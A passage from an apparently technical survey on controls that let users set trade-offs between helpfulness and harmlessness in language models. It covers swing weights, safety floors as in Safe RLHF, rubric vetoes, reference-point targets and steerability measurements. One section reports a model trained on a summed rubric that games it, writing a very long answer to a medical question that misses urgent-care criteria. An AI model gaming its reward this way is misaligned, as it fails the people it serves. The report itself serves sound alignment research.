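Analysts can check a user's answers against each other. The swing weights above imply that (8, 0) and (6, 2) are equally good. If the user finds one of them clearly better, at least one answer needs revising. Because of the prominence effect, asking the user to adjust one option until the two seem equal is probably safer than asking for a choice. With three or more attributes, the ratios also have to agree. Someone who rates helpfulness twice as high as safety and safety twice as high as brevity should rate helpfulness four times as high as brevity. Montibeller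 and von Winterfeldt report that most analysts use simple methods such as swing weights, check them with a few trade-offs, and see the process as building preferences more than discovering them.

#### How much the remedies help

Fischer's *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) compared three ways of asking in two experiments. Monat gives the results on the same index:

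| Way of asking | Adjustment for the range (1 is full) |
|---|---|
| Direct importance | 0.12 |
| Swing weights | 0.62 |
| Trade-offs | 0.63 to 0.78 |

A later experiment, *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight*, also found that swing and trade-off weights were significantly more sensitive to the range than direct ratios. This is a large improvement, but someone could adjust perfectly for the range and still have started from weights that don't match what they want.

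Swing weighting can also fail if people misunderstand the question. In Monat's experiment with cars, prices spanned only $200, and 14% of people gave swing weights that ranked the cheapest car above a slightly better one costing $100 more. Monat treats this ranking as wrong, though a buyer short of money might disagree. The weights are more convincing evidence. Among the people whose ranking of the cars depended on the weighting method, the median swing weight for price was 0.33 over the $200 range, and the median importance weight was 0.36 over a personal range of about $10,000. They had apparently stated the general importance of price both times.

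Monat instead proposes keeping the importance weights and scoring each option on a scale from the person's own idea of terrible to their idea of excellent. This method gave the expected rankings for cars and televisions more often than swing weighting did, and about as often for electric guitars. But Monat chose examples with tiny price differences, where swing weighting is most likely to go wrong. Two thirds of the participants in the car experiment preferred importance weights, often because they found them less confusing. Less confusion matters for a control that people will use without an analyst.

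### A slider labelled "safety"

A typical slider for setting weights doesn't show the range of scores each weight covers, so users may imagine their own. Suppose a user pictures safety as running from instructions for a weapon to an answer that could hurt nobody, a gap of 50 points on the harmlessness reward model, and helpfulness as running from useless to excellent, a gap of 10 points. If both gaps matter equally to the user, 0.5 and 0.5 are sensible weights to enter. But a point of harmlessness is then worth 0.01 and a point of helpfulness 0.05, so a model that adds raw scores needs weights of about 0.17 on harmlessness and 0.83 on helpfulness. Entering 0.5 and 0.5 makes each point of harmlessness count five times as much, relative to helpfulness, as the user intends.

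How much the possible answers differ in harmlessness also changes from prompt to prompt. He et al. asked their steerable model for the real identity of the Green Arrow, a comic-book hero, with a weight of 0.91 on harmlessness, and it gave the name. The slider looks the same for this question as for one about medicines, even though hardly any answer about the Green Arrow could do harm and answers about medicines can differ enormously in harmlessness.

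Most of the evidence on stated weights comes from people choosing among cars, sites or policies. Only some of it has a counterpart among users of language models:

| Expected problem with sliders | Evidence from language-model users |
|---|---|
| People ignore the range | Indirect: some users found sliders hard to judge when they couldn't imagine the extremes |
| Splitting a quality raises its total weight | None here, extrapolated from decision analysis |
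| People give qualities similar weights | Suggestive: average importance ratings are close together |
| The starting position pulls the answer | None here, extrapolated from anchoring studies |
| The most important quality counts for more in choices than in matching | None here, extrapolated from consumer and policy choices |
| Stated importance doesn't match what people reward | Tested, with mixed results |

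The indirect evidence on ranges comes from *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026), in which 12 people used on-screen controls to adjust a model's writing. Eleven preferred sliders for qualities that vary by degree, such as formality and humour. But participants said they had to learn what an adjustment meant, especially for qualities whose extremes were hard to imagine. Showing an example response at each end of the slider might help.

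The largest body of data is PRISM, a collection of ratings from late 2023. Before talking to any model, participants rated the importance of several qualities on separate scales from 0 to 100. In the sample that Chen and colleagues analysed, the averages were 89.6 for helpfulness, 88.7 for factuality, 86.8 for fluency and 80.5 for safety. Turning the averages for all seven qualities they studied into weights would give helpfulness 16% and safety 15%, compared with 14% each if the weights were equal. This looks like the equalising bias, but participants didn't have to trade one quality against another, and only 33 of the 1,396 gave all seven the same rating.

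*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) reports that these ratings weren't highly correlated with the reasons participants later gave for choosing a response. Chen and colleagues then compared the ratings with the responses people scored highly. People who gave a quality high priority didn't favour responses that scored higher on a text measure of that quality, but they did favour responses from models that other participants perceived as strong on it. The text measures may not have captured what people meant by words such as "factual", so the weak match doesn't prove that people misjudge their own priorities.

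Participants' concrete requests predicted how much weight they gave length in their ratings, but their priorities among the seven qualities didn't. Those who asked for shorter answers in their written feedback, even in earlier conversations, gave length less weight, and those who asked for longer answers gave it more. A request for shorter answers may therefore reveal a preference that users can't express with helpfulness and safety sliders.

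A system can also avoid asking for numbers. *Steerable Chatbots* (Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues, 2025) tested three controls with 14 people planning everyday activities. The first was a slider, such as one from budget to luxury restaurants. The second showed sample responses at different settings and had the user pick the best, repeating this until the choices settled. The third adjusted the setting in the background based on the user's replies. The results suggest that such controls can fit people's preferences better than prompting alone, but each controlled only one preference at a time, so nobody had to weigh one quality against another. If a developer used sample responses to set helpfulness against safety, users would see how each setting changed the responses. But they would be choosing instead of matching, so someone who considers safety most important might end up with a more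 cautious model than their trade-off answers would imply.

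## Are minimum levels better than weights for must-haves?

Some wishes aren't really trade-offs. Someone asking about medicines may want an answer that isn't dangerous and, as long as that holds, is as helpful as possible. People often screen options in this way, and a developer can build a control around it. The user picks one quality to maximise and sets a floor, or minimum level, for each of the others:

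maximise J₁, subject to J₂ ≥ c₂, J₃ ≥ c₃, and so on.

A user who sets a minimum level for harmlessness doesn't have to say how many points of helpfulness a point of harmlessness is worth. Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) give this as a reason to prefer minimum levels in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, asking what a setting of "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" would mean. But if the minimum applies to average scores, as it usually does, the method still uses a weighted sum internally.

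### The optimiser finds the weight

The standard way to train with a floor is the Lagrangian method, which gives the floor a multiplier λ:

1. Train the model briefly on the reward r₁ + λr₂.
2. Measure the average of r₂ on new responses.
3. If it is below the floor, raise λ in proportion to the shortfall. If it is above, lower λ, but never below zero.
4. Repeat.

At any moment this is ordinary training with weights of 1/(1 + λ) on helpfulness and λ/(1 + λ) on harmlessness. Suppose the user sets a floor of 4 on average harmlessness for the medicine question, with β = 1 and a reference model that gives A, B and C equally often. The multiplier λ settles at about 0.96, giving weights of 0.51 and 0.49. The model then gives the full list (A) 56% of the time, the general answer (B) 6% and the refusal (C) 37%, and averages 5.87 on helpfulness and 4.00 on harmlessness. A user guessing the weights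 would need to be very precise, because weights of 0.6 and 0.4 (λ = 0.67) would give an average harmlessness of about 0.5.

If the most helpful answers already meet the minimum for harmlessness, as they might for cooking questions, the multiplier falls to zero and training maximises helpfulness alone. This is safer than a user setting the harmlessness weight to zero, because the multiplier rises again if harmlessness drops below the minimum during training.

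The final multiplier also measures how sensitive the objective is to the floor, as *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) points out. In the example, raising the floor by 0.1 would lower helpfulness minus the KL penalty by about 0.096 points. A system could show users this reduction before they commit to a floor.

### An average of 4, or 4 every time

A floor of 4 on harmlessness can mean two things. Without a KL penalty, they lead to different models:

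| The floor applies to | Best policy | Average scores | Responses below 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average | A 60% of the time, C 40% | (6, 4) | 60% |
| Every response | B every time | (4, 4) | None |

If the minimum applies to the average harmlessness score, most users get the full list with no cautions, which scores 0, and the refusals bring the average up to the minimum. If it applies to every response, only B and C are allowed, and B is more helpful.

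The minimum on the average selects (6, 4), which equal weights can also select because it ties for the highest weighted sum. The minimum on every response selects B, which no weights on the two scores can select. Hayes and colleagues note that a required minimum makes a utility function nonlinear.

A minimum level for average safety lets very safe responses offset unsafe ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. They score each response for harm and count any score above zero as unsafe. If one response scores −10 and another scores 5, the average is −2.5, so the model passes although one response is unsafe. In one experiment, they started with a model that met the average limit even though nearly half its responses were unsafe, and further training with that limit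 didn't make it safer.

To fix this, they replace each cost C with max(C, 0), so a very safe response can't offset an unsafe one. For the medicine question, the reward becomes r₁ − λ · max(4 − r₂, 0). A scores 10 − 4λ, B scores 4 and C scores 0, so B scores highest when λ is above 1.5. In the experiment, this kind of penalty reduced the number of unsafe responses.

The measured violation can never be negative, so the usual update can raise the multiplier but never lower it. A model that samples its responses will almost always have some small chance of giving a bad one, so the multiplier may never settle. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty instead.

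### Safe RLHF and what followed

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) introduced this approach to language models. The paper first wrote the limit as a requirement on every response, then relaxed it to an average because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that every possible response is safe.

Safe RLHF asked annotators to compare responses on helpfulness and harmlessness separately, then trained a reward model on the helpfulness comparisons and a cost model on the harmlessness ones. Comparisons can show that one response is less harmful than another, but not whether either is safe enough, so they can't set a minimum level. Annotators therefore also labelled each response as safe or unsafe, and the cost model was trained to score safe responses below zero and unsafe ones above it.

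After three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses fell from 53.08% for the original model, Alpaca-7B, to 2.45%, and people also rated the final model as more helpful. Not all of this improvement came from the multiplier, because the researchers also collected new data each round and, from the second round on, added prompts that had provoked harmful answers.

Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved one quality but worsened the other, and the moderate weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than the adjustable multiplier. In theory, a fixed weight equal to the final multiplier should produce the same model if training runs to completion. Either the seven weights missed the right value or changing the weight during training helped. The comparison supports using the multiplier to find a good model in practice, but it doesn't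 rule out reaching the same trade-off with a fixed weight.

The floor can be on helpfulness instead of safety. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) maximises safety with a floor of −0.647 on average helpfulness. In a test where the policy only had to choose between two existing responses, helpfulness rose from −0.887 to −0.648, just short of the floor, and safety rose from −1.900 to −1.603. Both improved, so this was a fairly easy case.

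Agnihotri and colleagues state their floors as win rates, which are easier to understand than raw scores. A floor of 0.6 on harmlessness, for example, would mean that people find the model's response more harmless than a comparison response at least 60% of the time. They tested the method on a model with 1.3 billion parameters, using normalised rewards:

| Method | Helpful | Humorous | Harmless |
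|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for helpfulness alone | 0.76 | −0.42 | −0.23 |
| Floors (MOPO) | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Rewards in the prompt (RiC) | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Weighted preference training (MODPO) | 0.04 | −0.09 | 0.08 |

MOPO did well overall, although RiC was slightly more harmless. But MOPO periodically resets each minimum level to a fraction of what an earlier version of the model reached, rather than using minimums chosen by a user. This is a sensible way to search for good trade-offs, but the minimum for a must-have shouldn't depend on how well the model performs.

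#### Floors while the model writes

Minimum acceptable levels differ between users, so retraining a model for each user would take a lot of compute. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* presents SITAlign, which applies the minimum levels during decoding. For each token, it estimates how the finished response would score with each of ten candidates, and calculates multipliers for the minimum levels with a quick approximation. The paper calls this satisficing, but SITAlign still maximises one reward rather than taking the first acceptable option, as Herbert Simon's satisficer does.

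To see where a minimum might be set, the researchers grouped responses by their scores from a harmlessness reward model, which ranged from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged over 90% of those scoring at least −12 to be harmless. A minimum of −12 therefore has a practical meaning, but up to a tenth of the responses that meet it could still be harmful.

With a floor on harmlessness, SITAlign's win-or-tie rate for helpfulness was 22.3% better than that of MOD, a decoding method that uses weights. MOD did better on harmlessness, so some of the difference may reflect the different balance each method struck between the two goals. A comparison at equal harmlessness would be more informative. SITAlign also applies its floors to expected scores at each token, which doesn't guarantee that any given finished response meets them. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) likewise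 leaves the model frozen and sets the trade-off between reward and cost during decoding.

### Vetoes in rubric rewards

For open-ended tasks, developers increasingly train models with rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge model checks one by one. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) labels some criteria "Essential", meaning a response is invalid without them. But if the reward is a weighted sum, an essential criterion only has a larger weight, and a response can make up for missing it by meeting enough minor ones.

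*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a severe case of this failure. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions and measured both its coverage of detailed rubric criteria and its appropriateness, using separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly. In response to "My baby has a fever", the model trained on a weighted sum wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

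They then changed how the criteria combined:

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in groups, where all in a group must hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Rewritten groups with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
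| One overall score for the original list | 36.7 | 34.9 |

A failure clause names something, such as delaying urgent care, that voids a whole group of criteria. Changing the weights didn't help, while grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the loss. But partial credit and a single overall score did about as well as strict groups, so the results are better evidence against adding up separate criteria than for all-or-nothing rules. Every version remained well below the untrained model on appropriateness, perhaps because the groups' scores are still added together.

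Other methods can veto the whole reward. *CARE* (2026) sets the reward to 0 if the response fails any hard criterion. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), a confirmed pitfall cancels the credit for both the answer and the rubric. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains agents to act safely, is less strict. Breaking a non-negotiable criterion gives one dimension a penalty score, which then enters a weighted average with the other dimensions' scores.

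For the medicine question, a veto could multiply helpfulness by 0 whenever harmlessness is below 4. B then earns 4, while A and C earn 0, just as when the reward is the lower of the two scores. With β = 1, exact training nearly always gives B, but it still gives A about once in 57 responses. To rule A out completely, the developer would have to check responses before showing them. Dai and colleagues also recommend checks outside the model.

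The tie between A and C is another weakness. If a request has no acceptable helpful answer, a dangerous reply and a refusal both get zero reward, so training on this reward doesn't favor the refusal. Subtracting a penalty for dangerous replies would fix this.

### What can go wrong with a floor

A small scoring error usually changes a weighted sum only a little, but near a floor it can determine whether a response is rejected. If B's true harmlessness is exactly 4 and the scorer's errors are symmetric, a floor of 4 rejects B about half the time. Such errors can be frequent. The final cost model of Dai and colleagues, for example, misclassified about one response in seven. Wrong rejections also add up across floors. If five floors each independently rejected 5% of good responses, 23% of good responses would lose all their reward.

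*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested hard gates, which remove the credit for a criterion when its prerequisite fails. For example, good use of evidence might count only if the facts are right. The paper also tested soft gates, which reduce the credit according to how likely it is that the prerequisite failed. If a strong prerequisite has a 70% chance of being met, the dependent criterion keeps 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 76% of its credit. Averaged over three benchmarks, a Qwen2.5-7B model scored 64.0 with hard gates, 66.4 with a plain weighted sum and 72.6 with soft gates. Soft gates work well for training, but they don't enforce a strict minimum.

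Another remedy is to leave a margin. Agnihotri and colleagues apply the floor to a pessimistic estimate of the win rate instead of the measured one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) aims to guarantee that the trained model meets its safety limit with high probability. Safe RLHF doesn't offer this guarantee.

No mixture of the three medicine responses averages 6 on both qualities. If a user sets both minimums at 6, MAP, Wang and colleagues' method, can adjust the levels automatically, but the user may not want the system to decide which must-have to relax.

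Even when a floor can be met, it can greatly reduce helpfulness. Raising the average floor from 4 to 5 moves the best mixture from (6, 4) to (5, 5), which loses one point of helpfulness. If the floor applies to every response, raising it from 4 to 4.1 rules out B and leaves only the refusal. The multiplier doesn't reflect this sudden drop, so a system should show users the model's responses at several floors. Adding a floor on helpfulness wouldn't bring B back, because then no response would meet both floors.

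A floor gives no credit for exceeding it. With a harmlessness floor of 4, maximising helpfulness selects (6, 4) over (5.9, 8), giving up four points of harmlessness for a tenth of a point of helpfulness. Few users would want this. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) uses floors for hard requirements and a weighted sum for everything else. A developer could give harmlessness a floor and also include it in the weighted sum. Even weights of 0.1 on harmlessness and 0.9 on helpfulness would favour (5.9, 8), with a total of 6.11 against 5.8, and the floor would still apply.

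Without a KL penalty, a changing multiplier can make the model keep switching between A and C, as the adaptive weights in Chebyshev scalarization can. With an average floor of 4, the model spends 60% of training on A and 40% on C. This meets the floor on average, but developers usually release only the last version, which is either A or C.

A KL penalty smooths the jump, but Li and colleagues point out that standard methods may still fail to converge. Their algorithm first predicts the next policy and multiplier, then uses those predictions to make the update, which dampens the swings. They prove that the last policy converges to the best one if the model can represent any distribution over responses, and close to it for a real network. The proof requires that some policy exceeds every minimum.

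Constraint methods can also be slow to adjust their multipliers. Moskovitz and colleagues' constrained RLHF (2023) uses multipliers to stop training from pushing a reward past the point where it stops reflecting real quality. According to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), the function that kept those multipliers in range also made them slow to fall after the model had met its constraints. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) updates the logarithm of its multiplier, λ, by an amount proportional to λ itself. If λ has fallen to a tenth of its earlier value, the same violation raises it only about a hundredth as fast, so a minimum that the model has exceeded for a while may be slow to take effect again.

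### Floors and strict priorities

A strict priority ordering can also express a must-have, but it is much stricter than a minimum level. If harmlessness comes first, the model always refuses, because the refusal, C, scores 10 for harmlessness and helpfulness only breaks ties.

Requiring every response to score at least 4 on harmlessness is like putting harmlessness first but ignoring differences above 4. If every harmlessness score above 4 counts as 4, then A has 0 while B and C tie, and B wins because it is more helpful than C. This capped priority also works when no response meets the floor. If the best available harmlessness score is 3, a plain floor rejects every response, while the capped priority selects the one that scores 3. With several must-haves, the user can rank them, for instance by putting safety above accuracy.

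*Safe and Balanced* (Gu, Sel and colleagues, 2024) builds a similar priority into training, without multipliers. At each step, the algorithm checks all the limits. If the policy breaks one, the update only reduces that violation. Otherwise, the update improves the other objectives, while trying to avoid directions that help one and hurt another. On simulated robots, the method balanced reward and safety better than two earlier methods. Its theoretical guarantee is for a policy drawn at random from those that met the limits during training, not for the last one. The limits also apply to expected totals, so even though they take priority, a model trained this way on the medicine question could give the full list 60% of the time.

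## Can a user name target levels instead of weights?

A floor rules out everything below it. A user with no strict minimums could instead name a target level for each quality and let the system get as close as it can. As with a floor, the user doesn't have to say how many points of helpfulness a point of harmlessness is worth.

### Goals and reference points

Goal programming, which Abraham Charnes and William Cooper developed in the 1950s, is an early version of this idea. In its simplest form, it picks the option with the smallest total shortfall from the targets. Suppose someone wants an answer about medicines that scores 6 on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The full list (A) falls 6 points short on harmlessness, and the refusal (C) falls 6 short on helpfulness. The general answer (B) falls 2 short on each, for a total of 4, so the method picks B.

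Very high or very low targets cause problems. With a target of (10, 10), the total shortfalls of A, B and C are 10, 12 and 10, so B ranks last. Because no response can exceed these targets, minimising the total shortfall is the same as maximising an equally weighted sum. With a target of (3, 3), B has no shortfall, but neither does D, a worse answer that scores exactly (3, 3), so the two tie.

Andrzej Wierzbicki's reference-point method, from around 1980, handles both cases. It scores an option r by its smallest surplus over the target t, where a shortfall counts as a negative surplus:

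s(r) = the smaller of r₁ − t₁ and r₂ − t₂.

This is a simple achievement function, and the option with the highest value wins:

| Response | Target (6, 6) | Target (3, 3) | Target (9, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (10, 0) | −6 | −3 | −2 |
| B (4, 4) | −2 | 1 | −5 |
| C (0, 10) | −6 | −3 | −9 |
| D (3, 3) | −3 | 0 | −6 |

B now beats D even when both meet the target, because a larger surplus still counts. B wins whenever the two targets differ by less than 4 points. Analysts usually add a tiny multiple of the total surplus so a dominated option can't tie with a better one.

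The formula resembles a Chebyshev score, but the user moves the reference point instead of the weights. On a graph, the method starts at the target and moves diagonally until it meets the front, which works even where the front has a dent. Take the inward-curving front (10 − r₁)² + (10 − r₂)² = 100, on which every weighted sum selects an endpoint, (10, 0) or (0, 10):

| Target | Selected point | Smallest surplus |
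|---|---|---|
| (6, 6) | (2.93, 2.93) | −3.07 |
| (7, 5) | (4, 2) | −3 |
| (8, 4) | (5.22, 1.22) | −2.78 |
| (3, 1) | (4, 2) | 1 |

Like Chebyshev scalarization, the method can select any Pareto-optimal point. The user only has to make that point the target.

The user still has to say whether the target applies to each response or to the average. If a target of (6, 6) applies to the average, a coin toss between A and C is better than B, because it averages (5, 5) and so has a smallest surplus of −1, compared with −2 for B.

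### Asking a model for scores

A developer can apply an achievement function by drawing several responses, scoring them and keeping the best. Another approach is to train the model to write a response with given scores. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, did this in four steps:

1. Train a model to predict a response's scores from nearly 49,000 conversations that people had rated. The scores are whole numbers from 0 to 9 for seven attributes, including quality, humour and toxicity.
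2. Use this model to score the responses in other datasets.
3. Train a language model to produce each response when given the prompt and the response's scores.
4. Ask the language model for responses with a quality of 9, score what it writes, and train it again using the scores the responses actually earned.

The user then enters the scores they want. These needn't be high, since a game designer might want a character who is rude.

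If this training worked perfectly, the model would give only responses with the requested scores, in the same relative frequencies as in the training data. A request for (4, 4) would then produce B every time. The dent doesn't matter because this method doesn't maximise a weighted sum. But a request for (3, 3) would produce D, and training doesn't determine what a request for (6, 6) would produce, because no response has those scores.

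With GPT-4 as the judge, the larger SteerLM model scored 4.2% higher than ChatGPT 3.5 on 80 prompts. The test always set quality and helpfulness to 9 and all other attributes to 0, so it doesn't show that requesting a 5 produces a 5. *HelpSteer2* (2024) points out that the original method doesn't explicitly enforce the requested levels. Its revised version samples several responses and trains the model towards those that better match the request.

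In *Rewards-in-Context* (RiC), Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) also put scores in the prompt, but they wanted results on the Pareto front. Most responses in their dataset had middling scores and few were near the front, so they had the model generate new ones. They asked it for the maximum on every reward except one, and kept the responses that scored well on at least one reward. Their models' scores rose with the scores requested.

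RiC's users still enter weights, which the system converts into scores to request. The obvious conversion is linear, so that a weight of 0.7 asks for a score 70% of the way up the range. Yang and colleagues found that this gave a worse front than a more ambitious rule, which asks for the maximum on any reward with at least an equal share of the weight. For two rewards scored from 0 to 10, the rules compare like this:

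| Weights | Linear rule requests | RiC requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | (5, 5) | (10, 10) |
| 0.7, 0.3 | (7, 3) | (10, 6) |
| 0.9, 0.1 | (9, 1) | (10, 2) |

The linear requests all lie on a straight line between the extremes. If the front bulges outward, the model could reach higher levels than these requests specify. RiC often requests levels that the model can't reach, and relies on it getting as close as it can.

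#### Tasks with several steps

*Pareto Conditioned Networks* (Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé, 2022) applied the idea to agents that act over many steps. The network takes the current state, the total reward still wanted on each objective and the number of steps left, and predicts which action leads to that reward in that many steps. It trains on the agent's own past runs. If an action led to a total of (4, 3) over the next two steps, the network learns to choose that action when someone asks for (4, 3) in two steps.

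After each step, the system subtracts the reward from the request, as *Exploring the Pareto front of multi-objective COVID-19 mitigation policies using reinforcement learning* (2022) describes. If the user asked for (5, 5) in three steps and the first step earned (1, 2), the new request is (4, 3) in two steps.

A network trained to meet target levels can reach concave parts of the Pareto front, but it can learn the wrong behavior when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a gamble scores 10 half the time and 0 otherwise. The winning runs are labeled 10, so a network given a target of 10 learns to gamble, even though the gamble averages only 5. This problem doesn't arise when a fixed scorer rates a single written response, because the same response always gets the same score.

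### A preference as a direction

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ParetoHqD*, keep the weights but use them to choose a direction. They draw a ray from the ideal point through a point set by the weights. For scores from 0 to 10, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give a ray from (10, 10) through (7, 3). They collect the training responses on or near the Pareto front, pick the 100 closest to the ray and fine-tune a model on them. A second round of fine-tuning uses 50 responses generated by models from the first round.

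In the medicine example, B lies on the ray for equal weights, and it remains the closest of the three responses while the weight on helpfulness is between about 0.27 and 0.73. As with Chebyshev weights, a higher weight on a quality means accepting a smaller shortfall in it.

Gu, Wang and colleagues tested the method on a subset of a helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, which they built so that its front had a dent. Choosing training responses by weighted sum picked none from the dent. Choosing by direction did pick some, and the resulting models covered more of the front. This confirms the geometric argument, but they had to construct the dent. They describe the original dataset's front as convex.

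Their full method also beat RiC on hypervolume, 0.75 to 0.63, in less than half the GPU time. Only 7% of its responses had collapsed into repetition or a few words, compared with 42% for RiC. Most of the improvement seems to come from using a small, well-chosen training set, although they blame weighted sums for the collapses. When they chose a similarly small set of good responses by weighted sum, the collapse rate after one round of training was 6.7%, compared with 6.1% when they chose by direction.

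Looking for one front across a whole dataset is also a problem because it compares responses to different prompts. A good recipe can easily score high on both helpfulness and harmlessness, so it may dominate every possible answer about medicines. The "high-quality" data may therefore include too many easy prompts.

### Do models deliver the levels requested?

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, asked models to rewrite texts to change their reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary or length. Fixed formulas measured each attribute on a scale from 0 to 1. The prompts described the changes in words, such as "slightly more formal", and the scoring allowed for the vagueness of such phrases.

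They measure the distance between the requested levels and those obtained, then split the error into two parts. Suppose a text scores 0.4 for difficulty and 0.4 for formality, and the user wants difficulty raised to 0.7 with no change in formality. The model produces (0.6, 0.6):

- The steering error is the distance from (0.7, 0.4) to (0.6, 0.6), about 0.22.
- The miscalibration is the error along the requested direction divided by the requested change, 0.1/0.3 = 0.33.
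- The side effect is the sideways error divided by the distance the text actually moved, 0.2/0.28 = 0.71.

Llama-3.3-70B had the smallest median side effect of the Llama models, at 0.72, which is about as bad as in this example. Its median steering error was 0.45, compared with 0.77 for choosing levels at random. Larger models were less miscalibrated, but their side effects were hardly smaller. All the models date from spring 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

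Harder texts are usually more formal, and the models tended to change both together. Llama-3.3-70B's steering error was 0.54 when a request went against this pattern, such as one for harder but less formal text, and 0.40 when a request followed it. This matters for helpfulness and harmlessness too, because users are most likely to need a control for combinations the model doesn't produce by default.

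Sampling more responses helped. The best of four responses from a model with 8 billion parameters had a median error of 0.40, slightly lower than the error for a single response from GPT-4.1. Reinforcement learning with the steering error as a penalty worked even better. In a simpler test with only difficulty and formality, it cut the small model's average error from 0.30 to 0.12, while the best of 128 samples from the original model reached 0.21. Side effects didn't fall, but the original model had kept them low partly by copying the text unchanged, which it did for 13% of requests.

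#### The right direction, but not far enough

Kim and Khalid (2026), in *You Can't Prefer Emotions You Don't Sample*, tested whether a model's emotional tone follows a requested number. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to match targets from −1 (very unpleasant) to 1 (very pleasant), and a separate model measured the tone of its responses. The requested and measured levels correlated strongly (0.94), but each extra point requested raised the measured level by only 0.26, so a request for 1 produced about 0.19. For arousal, or how excited the tone is, the increase per point was 0.13.

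Correlation ignores the size of the change, so it can't detect this problem. A developer could relabel the control so that the number shown matched the tone produced, but the control would then end at about 0.19.

Kim and Khalid trained the model by sampling responses and rewarding those closer to the target. Even when they asked for extreme emotions, few samples were extreme, so they had few close matches to reward. Using more extreme targets and more varied samples raised the slope for pleasantness to 0.40 but barely changed the slope for arousal. They didn't check whether human readers noticed the difference.

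#### Hitting several numbers exactly

Developers can also adjust a model's internal activity while it writes. *Evaluating the Smooth Control of Attribute Intensity in Text Generation with LLMs* (2024) compares one such method with phrases such as "a little bit angry". *Precise Attribute Intensity Control in Large Language Models via Targeted Representation Editing* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of adjustment to aim at exact levels. A small network predicts the finished response's scores from the model's internal state, and at each token the method nudges that state to reduce the squared distance between the predicted scores and the targets.

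The targets covered five attributes, each scored from 0 to 4. Among responses that had initially missed, the method hit all five targets in 7% to 31% of cases, compared with 2% to 9% for putting the target scores in the prompt. Matching five scores exactly is a strict test, but the total distance from the five targets also improved unevenly. For Llama-3.2-3B on general dialogue with a high target, it fell only from 2.19 to 2.16. In the best case, a target of 2 on every attribute of a programming answer, it fell from 2.95 to 1.95.

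### Are numbers the problem?

These misses may partly reflect how language models handle numbers. *AttriCtrl* describes a similar problem in image generators, whose text encoders work with discrete tokens instead of continuous values. Cheng and colleagues raised the same problem with RiC and replaced the scores with the index of a utility function. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) trains a model on written feedback instead of scores. That model stayed close to its starting point, while the paper's own version of SteerLM drifted far from it and produced much less natural text by a standard measure.

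*From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* compares instructions such as "formality: 2/7" with a method that adjusts the model during decoding. As judged by a language model, the output changed more steeply with the requested level under the decoding method on 29 of 35 dimensions. A steeper response isn't always more accurate, but it helps if the output usually changes less than requested.

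Kim and Khalid's results suggest the format isn't the main obstacle, at least for emotion. They replaced the written numbers with a learned signal fed directly to the model, but the slope was no better, at 0.21 or less. If the model rarely produces the requested kind of response, changing how the user asks for it won't help much.

### Targets that are impossible or too easy

Chang and colleagues assume that every request is feasible, but a user who asks for (6, 6) on the medicine question doesn't know that no response reaches it. The reference-point method still gives a sensible answer, B. A model trained on scores has no such rule, so it might produce B or satisfy one number and ignore the other. Impossible requests may also have contributed to RiC's collapsed responses, though methods that don't put scores in the prompt also collapsed often.

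A target that is too easy can make responses worse without anyone noticing. Suppose a user saves a target of (6, 6) and then asks for a recipe, for which the model could score (9, 10). An achievement function would rank the (9, 10) recipe higher than one that only meets the target, because its smallest surplus is 3. A model that has learned to match scores exactly would write a less helpful and less safe recipe. The squared distance that Zhang and colleagues use has the same effect, because it penalises exceeding a target as much as falling short of it.

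A reply can be too long or too formal, so a developer could use squared distance for qualities like these, which have a right amount, and an achievement function for those where more is better. Training only on responses near the Pareto front, as ParetoHqD does, also reduces the risk of a needlessly poor response but doesn't remove it.

### Helping users choose a target

Reymond and colleagues let the user see the trade-offs their agent has found before choosing one. For a language model, an interface could show the range left for the other targets as the user sets each level. If the user judged the medicine answers by their averages and set harmlessness to 4, the helpfulness control would stop at 6. If every response had to meet the target, it would stop at 4.

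Finding the attainable levels can take little computation. Zhang and colleagues sampled responses, kept the undominated ones and aimed new responses at the gaps between them. On the trade-off between coherence and complexity, this method found 69 undominated responses in 0.4 GPU hours, while a grid search found 45 in 3.3 hours and covered a smaller area. But the range of levels attainable on one set of prompts may be wrong for the next prompt.

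Most people don't know what a harmlessness of 4 looks like until they see an example. Instead of asking for numbers, a system could show A, B and C, let the user pick one, and store its scores as the target. A user who picks B sets the target to (4, 4) without seeing a number. This also avoids asking how important each quality is, a question that people answer inconsistently.

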